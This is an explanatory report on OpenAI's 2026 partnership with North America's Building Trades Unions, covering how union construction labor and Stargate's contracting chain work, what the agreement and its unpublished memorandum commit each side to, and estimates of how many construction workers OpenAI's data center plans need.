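# OpenAI's partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions

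## Who are the building trades unions, and how does a data center get built?

On 11 March 2026, OpenAI and North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 construction unions, announced that they would work together on building AI data centers in the United States. They said their cooperation would include training, labor standards, job-site safety and public policy (NABTU, 2026). OpenAI also promised to support TradesFutures, a nonprofit that prepares people for construction apprenticeships.

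A data center is a very large building full of computers, plus the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. OpenAI does not build data centers itself, and NABTU does not employ construction workers. Several layers of companies and unions lie between the two, and what their agreement can do for a worker on a site depends on those layers.

### The alliance and its unions

Workers belong to NABTU through their own unions. An electrician, for example, joins a local branch of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), which belongs to NABTU. The affiliates NABTU lists divide construction by craft. Besides the IBEW, there are unions for plumbers and pipefitters (the United Association, or UA), ironworkers, sheet metal workers, operating engineers (who run cranes and earthmovers), laborers, cement masons and plasterers, bricklayers, roofers, insulators, painters,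 boilermakers and elevator constructors, as well as the Teamsters, whose construction members mostly drive trucks. By NABTU's count, the affiliates represent over 3 million people in the United States and Canada.

Union members deal mostly with their local, which covers one craft in one territory. IBEW Local 446, for example, has about 500 members around Monroe, Louisiana. A local bargains over pay with contractors in its area, sends members to jobs, and trains apprentices jointly with those contractors. The national affiliate charters the locals and sets rules for the whole craft.

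NABTU handles the crafts' shared concerns. It lobbies governments, negotiates agreements that cover every craft on a large project, and maintains a procedure for settling disputes over which craft does which task. According to NABTU's *About Us*, it has more than 330 state, provincial and local councils, which bring together the locals of different crafts in an area. The Michigan council is important to OpenAI's first project under the partnership.

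The alliance also courts the companies that pay for construction. Its president, Sean McGarvey, started in the painters' union in Philadelphia in 1981 and has led NABTU since 2012. According to NABTU's *President Sean McGarvey*, he co-chairs joint committees with the American Petroleum Institute, the American Chemistry Council and the utility Southern Company, and he helped set up a program to win over investment firms on Wall Street and Bay Street, its Toronto counterpart. So the alliance has long made deals with big customers, as distinct from employers, though OpenAI is a new kind of customer.

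### The trades in a data center

Operating engineers first level the site. Laborers and cement masons pour the foundations, and ironworkers set the reinforcing bars and then put up the steel frame. Roofers close the building in. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI infrastructure, includes satellite images of several OpenAI sites at different stages of this work in early 2026. The sites in Wisconsin and New Mexico had foundations, while the one in Milam County, Texas, had steel framing and its first roof.

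None of that differs much from building a warehouse, but most of the money goes into the work inside. The IBEW (2025) put the electrical subcontractor's share of a data center's construction budget at 45% to 70%. As a union of electricians, the IBEW has an interest in a high figure, but the range is consistent with the amount of electrical work a data center needs. Power arrives at high voltage, passes through transformers and switchgear, and has to reach every rack of computers, with generators and batteries in reserve. Much of the work is heavy. In a story the IBEW (2025) printed, an electrician who had spent most of her career on data centers described "a lot of big conduit and wires" (conduit is the pipe that holds electrical cable), along with underground runs.

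Nearly all the electricity the computers use turns into heat, and removing it is mostly pipe work. The United Association's recruiting flyer for OpenAI's Michigan site, *Are you interested in long-term work on The Barn Data Center Project* (2026), called for journey-level workers to install underground plumbing, chilled-water piping, chillers, thermal tanks and the units that cool the air in the computer halls. Journey-level workers have finished an apprenticeship or proved equal skill. The union expected the site to need 600 to 700 of its members at the peak. Sheet metal workers make and hang the ducts, and insulators wrap the cold pipes.

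Toward the end of construction, workers connect the control systems and test everything under load. According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, which covers a campus in southern Ohio, a rural region will struggle to find enough controls technicians and commissioning specialists, as well as electricians, pipefitters, ironworkers and equipment operators.

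Some of the work is done off site. One electrical firm built a 100,000-square-foot workshop in Frederick, Maryland, to prefabricate parts for data centers across the river in Virginia. The firm employed 120 members of the Baltimore local there in 2025.

### How union construction labor works

A construction company may need 300 electricians this spring and only 40 by next winter, and every job eventually ends. American construction unions developed a system to handle this changing demand. Many companies share one contract, a union office assigns workers to jobs, and benefit funds aren't tied to any one employer.

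Ironworkers Local 512 (2023) defines signatory contractors as the construction companies with which the union has labor agreements. A company can sign an existing agreement instead of negotiating its own. In California, IBEW Local 302's *Inside Wireman Agreement* (2015) was a contract between the local and the regional association of electrical contractors, and it applied to any firm that signed a "Letter of Assent". The firm then had to follow the same wages and rules as its union competitors. Companies without such an agreement are open shop, and they compete with signatory contractors for the same work.

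The union office is the hiring hall. A contractor that has signed a union agreement calls the hall and asks for twenty electricians, for example. The hall works down its list of out-of-work members and refers twenty. When the job ends, they sign the list again. IBEW Local 48 (2015) in Portland, Oregon, runs an "exclusive" hall under some of its agreements, which means that an employer can get workers only by referral from the union. The NLRB's *Hiring Halls* explains that under federal law, a worker need not belong to the union to use the hall, and the union may not favor its members in referrals, though it may charge nonmembers a reasonable fee.

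The system appeals to contractors because they can shed workers as easily as they add them. IBEW Local 11's *Contractors Network*, a pitch to companies in Los Angeles, advertises this. Workers bear the risk of gaps between jobs, and to offset it the union offers them a good hourly rate, benefits that follow them from one contractor to the next, and a place on the list.

When no one is left on a local's own list, the hall takes in travelers, members of other locals who go where the work is. IBEW Local 131 in Michigan lists campgrounds in its territory for them and reminds them to register for the system that sends benefit contributions back to their home local. Data centers depend heavily on travelers because the jobs need more workers than the locals have. Meta, the owner of Facebook, expected 5,000 construction jobs at its site near Monroe, where Local 446 has 500 members, most of whom already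 had work. In 2025, IBEW Local 24 in Baltimore, which has 2,400 members, expected to need at least 1,000 workers for a single development in Frederick, and perhaps two or three times as many at the peak.

That work is welcome, but it can also ruin a local. The IBEW's newspaper gives Local 995 in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, as a cautionary example. The local held 90% of the electrical market until the 1980s. Then a nuclear power plant drew away hundreds of its members, and the local let nearly 1,000 nonunion electricians onto union jobs without making them full members. Chemical plants and other regular customers could not get electricians at the normal rate. Contractors who had not won work on the nuclear plant dropped the union and hired the people it had just trained. Local 995's business manager put its market share at 3% in 2025.

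How much the unions depend on data center work varies widely by place. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) describes data centers as still a small share of union construction nationally. In Columbus, Ohio, however, one apprentice, speaking to the magazine under a pseudonym, estimated that they make up 60 percent of her IBEW local's work.

Training money comes from the same contracts. A collective agreement sets an hourly package, which includes the wage and the contractor's payments into funds for things like pensions, health insurance and training. The UA's flyer for the Michigan site lists a wage of $53.15 an hour and a total package of $80.18. The flyer doesn't list how much of the remaining $27.03 goes to training. Trustees from both the union and the contractors run the training funds.

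NABTU puts the total for all its crafts at more than $2.5 billion a year, which supports over 1,900 training facilities in the United States and Canada. Because contributions depend on hours worked, the funds grow and shrink with construction activity, largely regardless of how many apprentices the industry will need in five years. A technology company that orders a data center from signatory contractors also pays into these funds indirectly, through the price of the building. OpenAI's promised support for TradesFutures is separate and goes toward preparing people for apprenticeships.

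### Stargate and its chain of companies

OpenAI launched its data center program, Stargate, in January 2025 with the software and cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The launch came with a commitment of $500 billion and 10 gigawatts (GW) of capacity. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. By September, when the partners announced five more sites, SoftBank (2025) described Stargate as "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform".

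Epoch AI found seven US sites under development in April 2026, with a total planned capacity of more than 9 GW, comparable to New York City's peak demand. Only the site in Abilene, Texas, was running, at about 0.6 GW. The plans keep changing. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene but then decided to put that capacity elsewhere. The table gives Epoch AI's figures and the companies at each site.

| Site | Planned power (GW) | Developer | Owner of the computers |
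|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Crusoe | Oracle |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Vantage | Oracle |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SB Energy (SoftBank) | SoftBank |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Vantage | Oracle |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Related Digital | Oracle |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank |

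OpenAI uses the computing power at all seven sites. Other companies own the computers and develop the sites, so OpenAI's name does not appear in the last two columns.

The data center in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, involves the full chain of companies. OpenAI will run its models there. Oracle leases the buildings, fills them with its own computers and sells the computing power to OpenAI. *Saline Township, Michigan Data Center* (2026), published by Oracle, presents the site as an Oracle data center and invites applications for jobs there. The landlord is a developer, Related Digital. According to Oracle (2026), Related Digital put up the equity together with funds affiliated with the investment firm Blackstone, and borrowed the rest from lenders led by funds managed by the bond manager PIMCO. Walbridge, a Detroit construction company, is the general contractor, which means it manages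 the whole job and hires specialist firms for most of the work.

Construction Owners' *Walbridge Constructs $16 Billion Michigan AI Data Center Campus* names several of those firms, including Motor City Electric, Progressive Mechanical and John E. Green. Firms like these request workers through the union hiring hall and pay their wages. More than 700 union tradespeople were working on the campus by June 2026. Walbridge says the project's supply chain includes contractors, tradespeople and manufacturers from 14 states, among them a Michigan company that assembles mechanical and electrical equipment on frames, ready to install.

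Each company in the chain has separate contracts with the companies next to it, so a problem passes from one contract to the next. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Oracle is the main tenant at the New Mexico site and that a subsidiary of the investment firm Blue Owl is responsible for construction. When problems with the site's energy supply threatened its schedule in September 2026, Oracle sent its landlord a formal notice that would let it delay payments if the campus opened late. OpenAI will use the chips there, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, but the notice concerned Oracle's contract.

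The newest and largest project has fewer intermediaries. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease on about 8 GW of computing capacity in Pike County, Ohio, at the campus Data Center Frontier wrote about. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus, and OpenAI will rent directly from SB Energy rather than through Oracle.

Even in Ohio, though, OpenAI will not employ the electricians. A promise from OpenAI about pay, safety or union hiring doesn't bind any employer until somebody writes it into a contract further down the contracting chain. This has happened in Michigan. Mulcahy (2026), writing in the Michigan building trades' own newspaper, reported that a labor agreement between the state building trades council, Walbridge and Related Digital now covers the Saline Township job. OpenAI is not a party to it. The Ohio campus has its own signed memorandum of understanding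 with NABTU, a type of statement of intentions that courts often will not enforce.

OpenAI does have leverage as a customer. Before it commits to a site, it can tell the developer that it wants signatory contractors on the job. That leverage is probably strongest where OpenAI is the tenant, as in Pike County. Where Oracle holds the lease, OpenAI has to persuade Oracle, which then has to persuade the landlord. OpenAI's leverage is also strongest early, because once the leases are signed and the general contractor has hired its subcontractors, changing the labor terms means reopening other companies' contracts.

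## What did OpenAI and the unions agree to in March 2026?

The only firm commitment in the short joint press release of 11 March 2026 is that OpenAI will support the nonprofit TradesFutures. In the rest, the two sides say they intend to cooperate. In April, NABTU began to refer to a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. It may well go further than the press release, but neither side appears to have published it.

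### What the statement promises

According to the statement on NABTU's website, OpenAI "has also committed to supporting TradesFutures to expand training and recruitment". TradesFutures supports more than 270 short courses, which it calls Apprenticeship Readiness Programs, in 34 states. The courses help people get into union apprenticeships, especially people from groups the trades have seldom recruited. The statement doesn't include an amount or end date for OpenAI's support.

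The next commitment is softer, a promise to make an effort. OpenAI and NABTU "will work together to help ensure" that AI construction supports union careers, strengthens the unions' registered apprenticeships and brings economic opportunity to the places where it happens. (A registered apprenticeship combines paid work with classes, usually for three to five years, in a federally or state-approved program.) OpenAI could keep this promise even if the developer of some future site hired open-shop contractors, and the statement sets no figure or deadline for judging the effort. The commitment is broad, though, because it counts power plants and transmission lines as AI infrastructure along with data centers. Power plants and transmission lines are large jobs for the building trades in their own right.

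In the vaguest sentence, which also has the longest list, the two sides "seek to foster constructive engagement" on public policy, project entitlement, training, labor standards, safety on the job and responsible growth in AI infrastructure. This means they hope to talk about these subjects and, presumably, to help each other with them.

"Project entitlement" is a developer's term for getting the land-use and other approvals a project needs before construction. A data center on farmland may need a township board to rezone the land and approve the site plan, and state agencies to issue permits for drainage or backup generator exhaust. Boards often hold public hearings before they vote, and neighbors come to object. A building trades council can send members who live nearby to speak in favor. Apart from labor, this support may be the most useful thing the unions can offer OpenAI. The Engineering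 News-Record article *Infrastructure Investor BlackRock Makes $100M Pitch to Train More Craft Workers* described a March uptick in the number of states considering laws to pause or restrict data center construction.

The statement mentions "labor standards" but makes no promise about wages or union hiring. It names no site or pay rate, and OpenAI does not commit to using contractors that have signed union agreements. ENR noted at the time that the statement also does not address project labor agreements. Some of this vagueness was probably unavoidable, since OpenAI employs none of the construction workers.

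The unions promised even less. McGarvey said they were "ready to deliver", but NABTU did not commit to supplying a specific number of workers, giving OpenAI's sites priority over other customers' sites, or refraining from strikes. He summarized the partnership by saying it "commits to shared values".

### The money

Officials on both sides put the amount at $1.5 million over five years. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gave that figure in Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure*, and Marina Zhavoronkova, who runs TradesFutures, gave it to ENR.

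That is $300,000 a year. The unions and their contractors spend more than $2.5 billion a year on training, so OpenAI's contribution adds about 0.01 percent. It is also small compared with what OpenAI has offered the towns that host its sites. In June 2026, OpenAI and four of its partners on the Michigan project promised $10 million to improve a recreation center in the city of Saline, according to OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026).

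The grant is trivial for the whole apprenticeship system but can matter to a young nonprofit. Still, it seems unlikely that either side made the deal for the money. In the joint statement, Zhavoronkova thanked OpenAI for the investment but put more weight on what it "signals" about the company's interest in good careers in the places where it plans to build. The unions want the construction work, which is worth far more to them than the grant. OpenAI wants enough skilled workers to do that work, and allies while it seeks permission to build.

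### The announcement at BlackRock's summit

Altman and McGarvey announced the partnership in Washington, at a conference for people who finance and build infrastructure. The asset manager BlackRock, its subsidiary Global Infrastructure Partners and the news company Semafor hosted the event. BlackRock's *2026 Infrastructure Summit* (2026) lists among the speakers the US transportation secretary, several senators, the heads of Chevron and the power company NextEra, and Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, where the partnership's first project would be. BlackRock launched its own $100 million fund for training in the trades on the same day.

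Altman explained the deal in an interview on stage. Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, does not identify the interviewer, but Blaze Media's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026) names him as Bayo (Adebayo) Ogunlesi, the chairman and chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners. Ogunlesi is also on BlackRock's board, according to a biography in *A Discussion on Infrastructure*, a document from CalPERS, California's public pension fund. He joined OpenAI's board in January 2025. That would explain why the interviewer said "we" of both companies, as in "we're building our own chip" and "we at BlackRock share that view". As an OpenAI director, he was unlikely to ask Altman hard questions.

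Ogunlesi asked Altman what he and McGarvey had agreed to. He added that McGarvey would be on stage later, so the audience could see whether their accounts matched. Altman talked for well over a minute about why he wanted the agreement, but did not mention any of its terms.

He said that people in the industry keep naming different bottlenecks for AI, first gas turbines, then transformers, memory chip factories and the data centers themselves. All of these are, in his words, "massively complex physical infrastructure", and all take a lot of skilled tradespeople to build. So whichever one is the bottleneck, the people he asks about speeding things up tell him that they need more trades workers. Earlier in the interview, he had described walking through one of the giant sites and finding 10,000 people there, from "all these different skilled trades".

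This is a reasonable case for training more people, but it overstates how much they would help. Additional electricians in Texas help when equipment has arrived and there is no one to install it, or when someone decides to build another factory. They will not shorten the wait for a turbine from a factory that already has years of orders. Lehane made the argument more directly to Axios, saying that OpenAI needs 20% more tradespeople than exist today to reach its goal of 10 GW of computing capacity by 2030. He also cited competition with China, as Altman and McGarvey did at the summit.

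Altman also made remarks that day that are in tension with the partnership. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports him saying that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labor and capital, and that this changes "if it's hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU" (the type of chip that runs AI models). He expects people to find new things to do eventually, after "a painful adjustment" over the next few years. Construction workers are better placed than many other union members, at least for now, because AI companies need them to put up the buildings. A union of office workers would understandably see an alliance with OpenAI differently.

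McGarvey's requests were more practical. According to ENR, he said, "We can attract and train workers, but we're a business too", and added that the unions need "long lead times" and need to be involved "earlier in the game".

Lead time matters because the unions train workers through multiyear apprenticeships. A local that hears about a large data center six months before work starts can't train new electricians in time, so it can only send the members it has and call in travelers from other locals. With three or four years' notice, it could take in a larger class of apprentices, who would be useful on the site well before they finished. Early involvement also gives the unions a say before the developer has picked its contractors.

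OpenAI should be able to give some of that notice. Altman complained in the same interview that infrastructure forces his company to "commit so far in advance". But its plans change, as they did at Abilene. If a local doubled its apprentice class for a project that then went elsewhere, it would have many second-year apprentices and no jobs for them. The unions therefore need early information backed by a commitment. Sean O'Brien, the president of the Teamsters, made a similar point when he told the summit that workers needed "trust and guarantees" as well as new career opportunities. The joint statement includes no commitment to share construction schedules and no guarantee of work.

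### The unpublished memorandum

Almost six weeks later, on 20 April, NABTU used its annual legislative conference to announce a labor agreement for the Saline Township site. In NABTU's *North America’s Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026), McGarvey called the project the first data center built under the unions' "historic Memorandum of Understanding" with OpenAI. Steve Claywell, of the Michigan building trades council, used the same term.

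The March statement does not use the word "memorandum". The two sides probably signed the document in March and wrote the press release as a summary, because the April release mentions only one earlier event, the announcement at the BlackRock summit. They may instead have drafted the memorandum in the weeks after the statement. OpenAI's June post about Michigan repeated the March wording on union careers and apprenticeships but did not mention the memorandum.

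The text of the memorandum is private, so outsiders can't tell how long the agreement lasts. The grant to TradesFutures runs for five years, but the cooperation on construction could have a different term or no set term.

They also can't tell which sites the memorandum covers. "First" implies that more will follow. The memorandum could cover every site where OpenAI uses the computers, only new ones, or only those where the developer is willing. The Pike County campus in Ohio has its own memorandum with NABTU, as OpenAI noted in August, which would seem unnecessary if OpenAI's memorandum already covered all of its sites. But this is weak evidence, because SB Energy owns that campus and may have dealt with the unions before OpenAI joined the project.

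The largest unknown is what OpenAI has to do. It may have promised to require a union agreement from every developer it rents from, or only to encourage one or introduce the developer to the local building trades council. The difference matters a great deal to contractors bidding on the work and electricians hoping to do it. The document's title also doesn't determine whether a court would enforce it. Courts generally look at whether the parties meant to bind themselves and whether the terms are definite enough to apply, and some memorandums pass that test.

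Even an unenforceable memorandum could affect how both sides act. OpenAI plans to build for years and will need approvals in many more towns. If it let a developer shut the unions out of one site, the local trades could skip the next zoning hearing or speak against the project there. The unions also have a reason to honor the memorandum, since OpenAI could put its next site in a region where most construction is open shop. This pressure works best while both sides expect more business from each other, so it would do little for the workers on a project that turned out to be the last.

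### Why the March deal is not a national project labor agreement

Some accounts greatly overstate the March deal. AI CERTS's *Labor Union AI Partnerships Reshape U.S. Tech Hub Construction*, a blog post from a company that sells professional certifications, says the deal centers on project labor agreements (PLAs) "for dozens of data centers nationwide". A PLA is a collective agreement, made before work starts, that sets the terms of employment for all the trades on one construction project. The post carries a notice that some of its content may be AI-generated.

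That description is wrong. The joint statement does not include a project labor agreement or specify a number of data centers. In April, Epoch AI could find only seven OpenAI sites under development in the United States.

The confusion may come from the unions' own shorthand. In its summary of the April conference, NABTU (2026) announced "the first project labor agreement under its national Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI". The memorandum is national, but the labor agreement covers only Saline Township. If that agreement was the first under the memorandum, there were also none in March.

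The unions will therefore have to negotiate any binding agreement for a future site separately, with the companies building there. The parties in Michigan announced such an agreement less than six weeks after the summit.

### The earlier partnership with the teachers' union

Axios noted that OpenAI had formally partnered with a union once before. In the summer of 2025, it joined the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has about 1.9 million members, to start the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training center in New York. That partnership is nine months older than the one with NABTU and has already had some difficulty, so it gives some indication of how these arrangements develop.

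Altman signed the founding agreement on 10 June 2025 with Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, and Michael Mulgrew, who leads its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers. According to OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025), the academy is to train 400,000 teachers by 2030, about a tenth of the country's teachers. OpenAI pledged $10 million over five years, $8 million of it in cash and the rest in computing access and technical help. The cash alone is more than five times what OpenAI later pledged to TradesFutures, also over five years. Microsoft and Anthropic, a rival AI company, are also funding the academy, and Education Week (2026) put the whole partnership at $23 million.

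The larger sum for the teachers' academy is understandable because teachers are potential users of OpenAI's products. The academy's members receive priority access to OpenAI's technology and credits to build classroom tools with it. Pipefitters are not much of a market for ChatGPT, but OpenAI needs them to build data centers and will pay for that work through its rent.

The academy held its first training session on 18 March 2026, a week after the announcement with NABTU (photograph in Education Week, 2026). By then the AFT was growing more critical of AI in schools, despite the companies' funding. In May, Weingarten called for wide cutbacks in students' use of technology in class (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). The union wanted no AI tools for elementary school students.

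The AFT also wanted rules that it could enforce against its own funders. In September 2026, after what the AFT described as "months of intense negotiations", Microsoft became the first company to accept a binding standard on safety and privacy in schools. "Anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list", Weingarten said in a statement that Education Week quoted. Nearly everything in OpenAI's March statement with the building trades fails her test because it is not legally enforceable.

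The document that Microsoft signed is also a memorandum. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *National AI Safety & Privacy Standard MOA* (2026) is a 31-page "Memorandum of Agreement" and is public. So a union and an AI company can put binding terms in a memorandum and publish them if both want to.

Anthropic signed a student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions on 10 November. According to Modan's *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (2026), the terms also apply to the company's existing contracts with school districts. Anthropic may use student and teacher information only for authorized educational purposes, and schools decide how long it keeps the data. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company may never sell student data or use it for targeted advertising, and that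 educators stay in charge of important decisions.

OpenAI does not appear to have signed. In September, Weingarten told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both "expressed willingness" and that she hoped they would sign soon. In its November report, NJTODAY.NEWS mentioned OpenAI only as a founding partner of the academy. Two of OpenAI's competitors have accepted enforceable terms, although OpenAI was the first company to pledge money to the teachers.

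The building trades got their first binding agreement much sooner than the teachers did, partly because construction unions have used standard agreements for decades and a contractor like Walbridge knows how to work under them. The teachers had to write rules for a new product and then persuade the companies that make it to sign. But the AFT asked the AI companies themselves for commitments, and OpenAI is not a party to the building trades' agreement in Michigan. OpenAI itself has promised $1.5 million for TradesFutures and expressed good intentions, but its other promises to the building trades are in a document that the public has not seen.

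## How many construction workers does OpenAI need?

OpenAI's plan for 10 GW of data centers in the United States would probably employ between 10,000 and 50,000 construction workers in an average year. Even the high end is only about 3% of the country's electricians, plumbers, pipefitters, and heating and cooling mechanics. OpenAI puts the figure at 20%, but it has used that number in contradictory ways and does not appear to have published the analysis behind it.

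### The two versions of the 20% figure

Lehane (2025) wrote that OpenAI's plans for the next five years would take about 20% of the people already working in certain skilled trades, and he gave mechanics and specialized electricians as examples. He mentioned this in passing in a letter of 27 October to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The letter was mostly about electricity, and in it he asked the government to aim for 100 GW of new energy capacity a year so that the United States would not fall behind China.

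By March 2026, the claim had changed. The version Axios reported was that OpenAI needs 20% more tradespeople than exist today to reach 10 GW by 2030.

Suppose a town has 100 electricians. Under the October claim, 20 of them would work for OpenAI's contractors. If those 20 had just finished a factory job, the town might not need to train anyone. Under the March claim, the town needs 120 electricians. The March claim follows from the October one only if all 100 are busy with other work that will continue. Lehane wrote in October that the country would need "many more" tradespeople than it has, but he didn't put a number on the increase. Axios paraphrased him in March instead of quoting him, so the reporter may have introduced some of the change.

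Other accounts differ on what the 20% covers. OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), a blog post from the same day as the letter, gave it as a share of the country's whole skilled trades workforce, for "new data centers and energy infrastructure". Axios' *OpenAI sees chance to reindustrialize U.S* described it as the share needed "for OpenAI's purposes alone". Global Construction Review's *OpenAI tells Trump to build 100GW of new power capacity a year* tied it to the six Stargate campuses OpenAI had announced, which total nearly 7 GW. The same percentage can't be right for all three of 7 GW, 10 GW, and data centers plus the power plants that supply them.

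Lehane attributed the figure to an analysis that OpenAI had commissioned. He didn't name its title or author or link to it, though he linked to sources for several other claims in the letter. Without the analysis, outsiders can't tell which trades it covered, whether it counted people who make equipment in factories, or whether the 20% refers to an average year or the busiest one.

### An estimate from person-years

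Figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, make an independent estimate possible. For CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, Navin Girishankar and the economist Karl Smith modeled how much labor the national AI build-out would take. They assumed 5 person-years of on-site work for each megawatt of data center, 6 for each megawatt of power generation, and 0.05 for transmission. A person-year is one person working full time for a year, or about 2,000 hours.

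Building 10 GW of data centers would take 50,000 person-years. If developers also had to build a new megawatt of generation for each megawatt of data center, the power plants would add 60,000, for a total of 110,000. Transmission would add only 500. Spread over five years, that is 10,000 workers at a time for the data centers alone, or 22,000 with the power plants. OpenAI will probably need a number somewhere in between, since some of its sites will use existing power. In Pike County, Ohio, OpenAI expects the first 800 MW to rely largely on the local utility's existing equipment, but everything after that needs new plants.

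The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that about 820,000 electricians, 505,000 plumbers and pipefitters, and 425,000 heating and cooling mechanics were employed in 2024. Data centers use these trades most, and together they employ about 1.75 million people. Even if all 22,000 of OpenAI's workers came from these trades, they would make up 1.3% of that total, while 20% would be 350,000 people.

For comparison, CSIS estimated how many extra skilled workers the entire American AI industry would need by 2030, beyond the growth BLS already projects. It used three scenarios, each modeled on an earlier technology:

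| Scenario | Historical model | When investment levels off | Extra skilled workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The dot-com boom and bust | Peaks in 2025 | about 63,000 |
| Middle | The personal computer in the 1980s | 2028 | more than 100,000 |
| High | Electrification and steel, 1870–1914 | Not before 2030 | more than 140,000 |

If OpenAI's 20% is a share of just these three trades, it equals 2.5 times the number of workers CSIS expected the whole industry to add in its high scenario. One company with 10 GW can't plausibly need that many.

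CSIS called its scenarios sensitivity tests rather than predictions. The industry has already exceeded the low scenario, which assumed that investment would peak in 2025, and the high scenario now looks less extreme than its name suggests. The high scenario assumes 50 GW of new generation by 2030. CSIS cut this from 80 GW, reasoning that AI chips sit idle about 40% of the time and that the extra chips needed as a result would slow the build-out. At just over 11 person-years per megawatt, 50 GW would require about 550,000 person-years of work, or 138,000 workers a year for four years. That is close to the published 140,000, so the published figure is mostly the labor coefficients multiplied by a guess about how many gigawatts will be built.

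The coefficient for electricians is less reliable than the total. CSIS estimated 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt, or 0.9 person-years, which would mean only 1,800 electricians in an average year for OpenAI's 10 GW. Electricians would then do 18% of the labor on a data center, which seems too low given the IBEW's figure of 45% to 70% of the construction budget for electrical subcontractors. The budget share includes equipment, but the gap is still very wide. CSIS's estimate is probably low because it took its mix of occupations from BLS data on companies that construct nonresidential buildings. Those are mostly general contractors, which hire other firms to do the wiring. If electricians did half the work, OpenAI would need about 5,000 of them in an average year, or 0.6% of the national total.

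### Checking the estimate against actual sites

The Michigan site supports the CSIS coefficient. The companies there expect about 2,500 construction workers for roughly two years, or 5,000 person-years. If the site is 1 GW, that is 5 person-years per megawatt. If it is 1.4 GW, according to Epoch AI, the figure drops to 3.6. It would be lower if 2,500 is the peak rather than the average, because a site has far fewer workers at the beginning and end.

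Altman's recollection of 10,000 people at a site he visited suggests a higher figure. In Rev's transcript, he was talking about "gigawatt campuses". If 10,000 people worked on a one-gigawatt campus for two years, that would be 20 person-years per megawatt, four times the CSIS figure. But visitors tend to see such sites when they are busy. He also mentioned building "around the clock", which requires more workers but doesn't show how long they stay. If the average workforce over the two years was half of what he saw, the figure would be 10 person-years per megawatt.

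The Ohio campus is the largest case and the hardest to interpret, because its jobs figure may include work on the power supply. OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs during a six-year build-out through 2032, for about 8 GW of computing. The 8 GW covers only the computers, and cooling will add to the campus's power draw. OpenAI's post at one point attributes the jobs to the data center itself. ConstructConnect's *NVIDIA, OpenAI Back 'World's Largest AI Data Center' at Ohio’s PORTS-Pike Site* lists them as part of a single project that also includes at least 10 GW of new generation and $4.2 billion of grid work. The power work is itself a large project, and the developer plans to spend $33 billion on the power plant, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

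"35,000 construction jobs" could mean 35,000 people on site every day for six years (210,000 person-years), 35,000 jobs that last a year each, or a peak of 35,000 workers. Based on the CSIS coefficients, 8 GW of data center and 10 GW of generation should take 100,000 person-years, an average of about 16,700 workers over six years. A peak of 35,000 would be about twice that average, which is normal for a large construction job. So the CSIS and OpenAI figures can both be right if OpenAI was giving the peak and included the power plants.

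The next table applies each of these figures to 10 GW over five years. The last column compares the resulting number of workers with the 1.75 million people in the three trades.

| Basis | Person-years per MW | Workers in an average year | Share of the three trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, if 1.4 GW | 3.6 | 7,000 | 0.4% |
| CSIS, data centers only | 5 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| CSIS, with new power plants | 11 | 22,000 | 1.3% |
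| Altman's 10,000 people, for two years | 20 | 40,000 | 2.3% |
| Ohio, if 35,000 people work all six years | 26 | 52,500 | 3.0% |

The estimates differ by a factor of seven, so they are too uncertain to quote to the nearest thousand. All are far below 20%, and the estimates in the last two rows are probably based on a busy period rather than the average.

### OpenAI's target has grown

OpenAI's goal of securing 10 GW of American capacity by 2029 is out of date. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* announced that the company had already passed it, having added more than 3 GW in 90 days.

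Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that OpenAI had "secured" 10 GW by signing contracts, but Epoch AI found only 0.6 GW running at the Stargate sites that same month. Most of the construction work for the original goal was therefore still to come. Contracted capacity is also an imprecise measure of new construction. Two of the three recent gigawatts came from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead*, and Amazon might have built some of those buildings for other customers anyway.

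OpenAI's newer goal is three times as large. In an April memo to investors, reported by Quartz (2026), the company put its capacity at 1.9 GW in 2025 and predicted 30 GW by 2030. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by the technology writer taekim, quotes the memo as saying that OpenAI had identified more than 8 GW. A source told taekim that the company had another 14 GW in sight, which would still leave it about 8 GW short of 30 GW.

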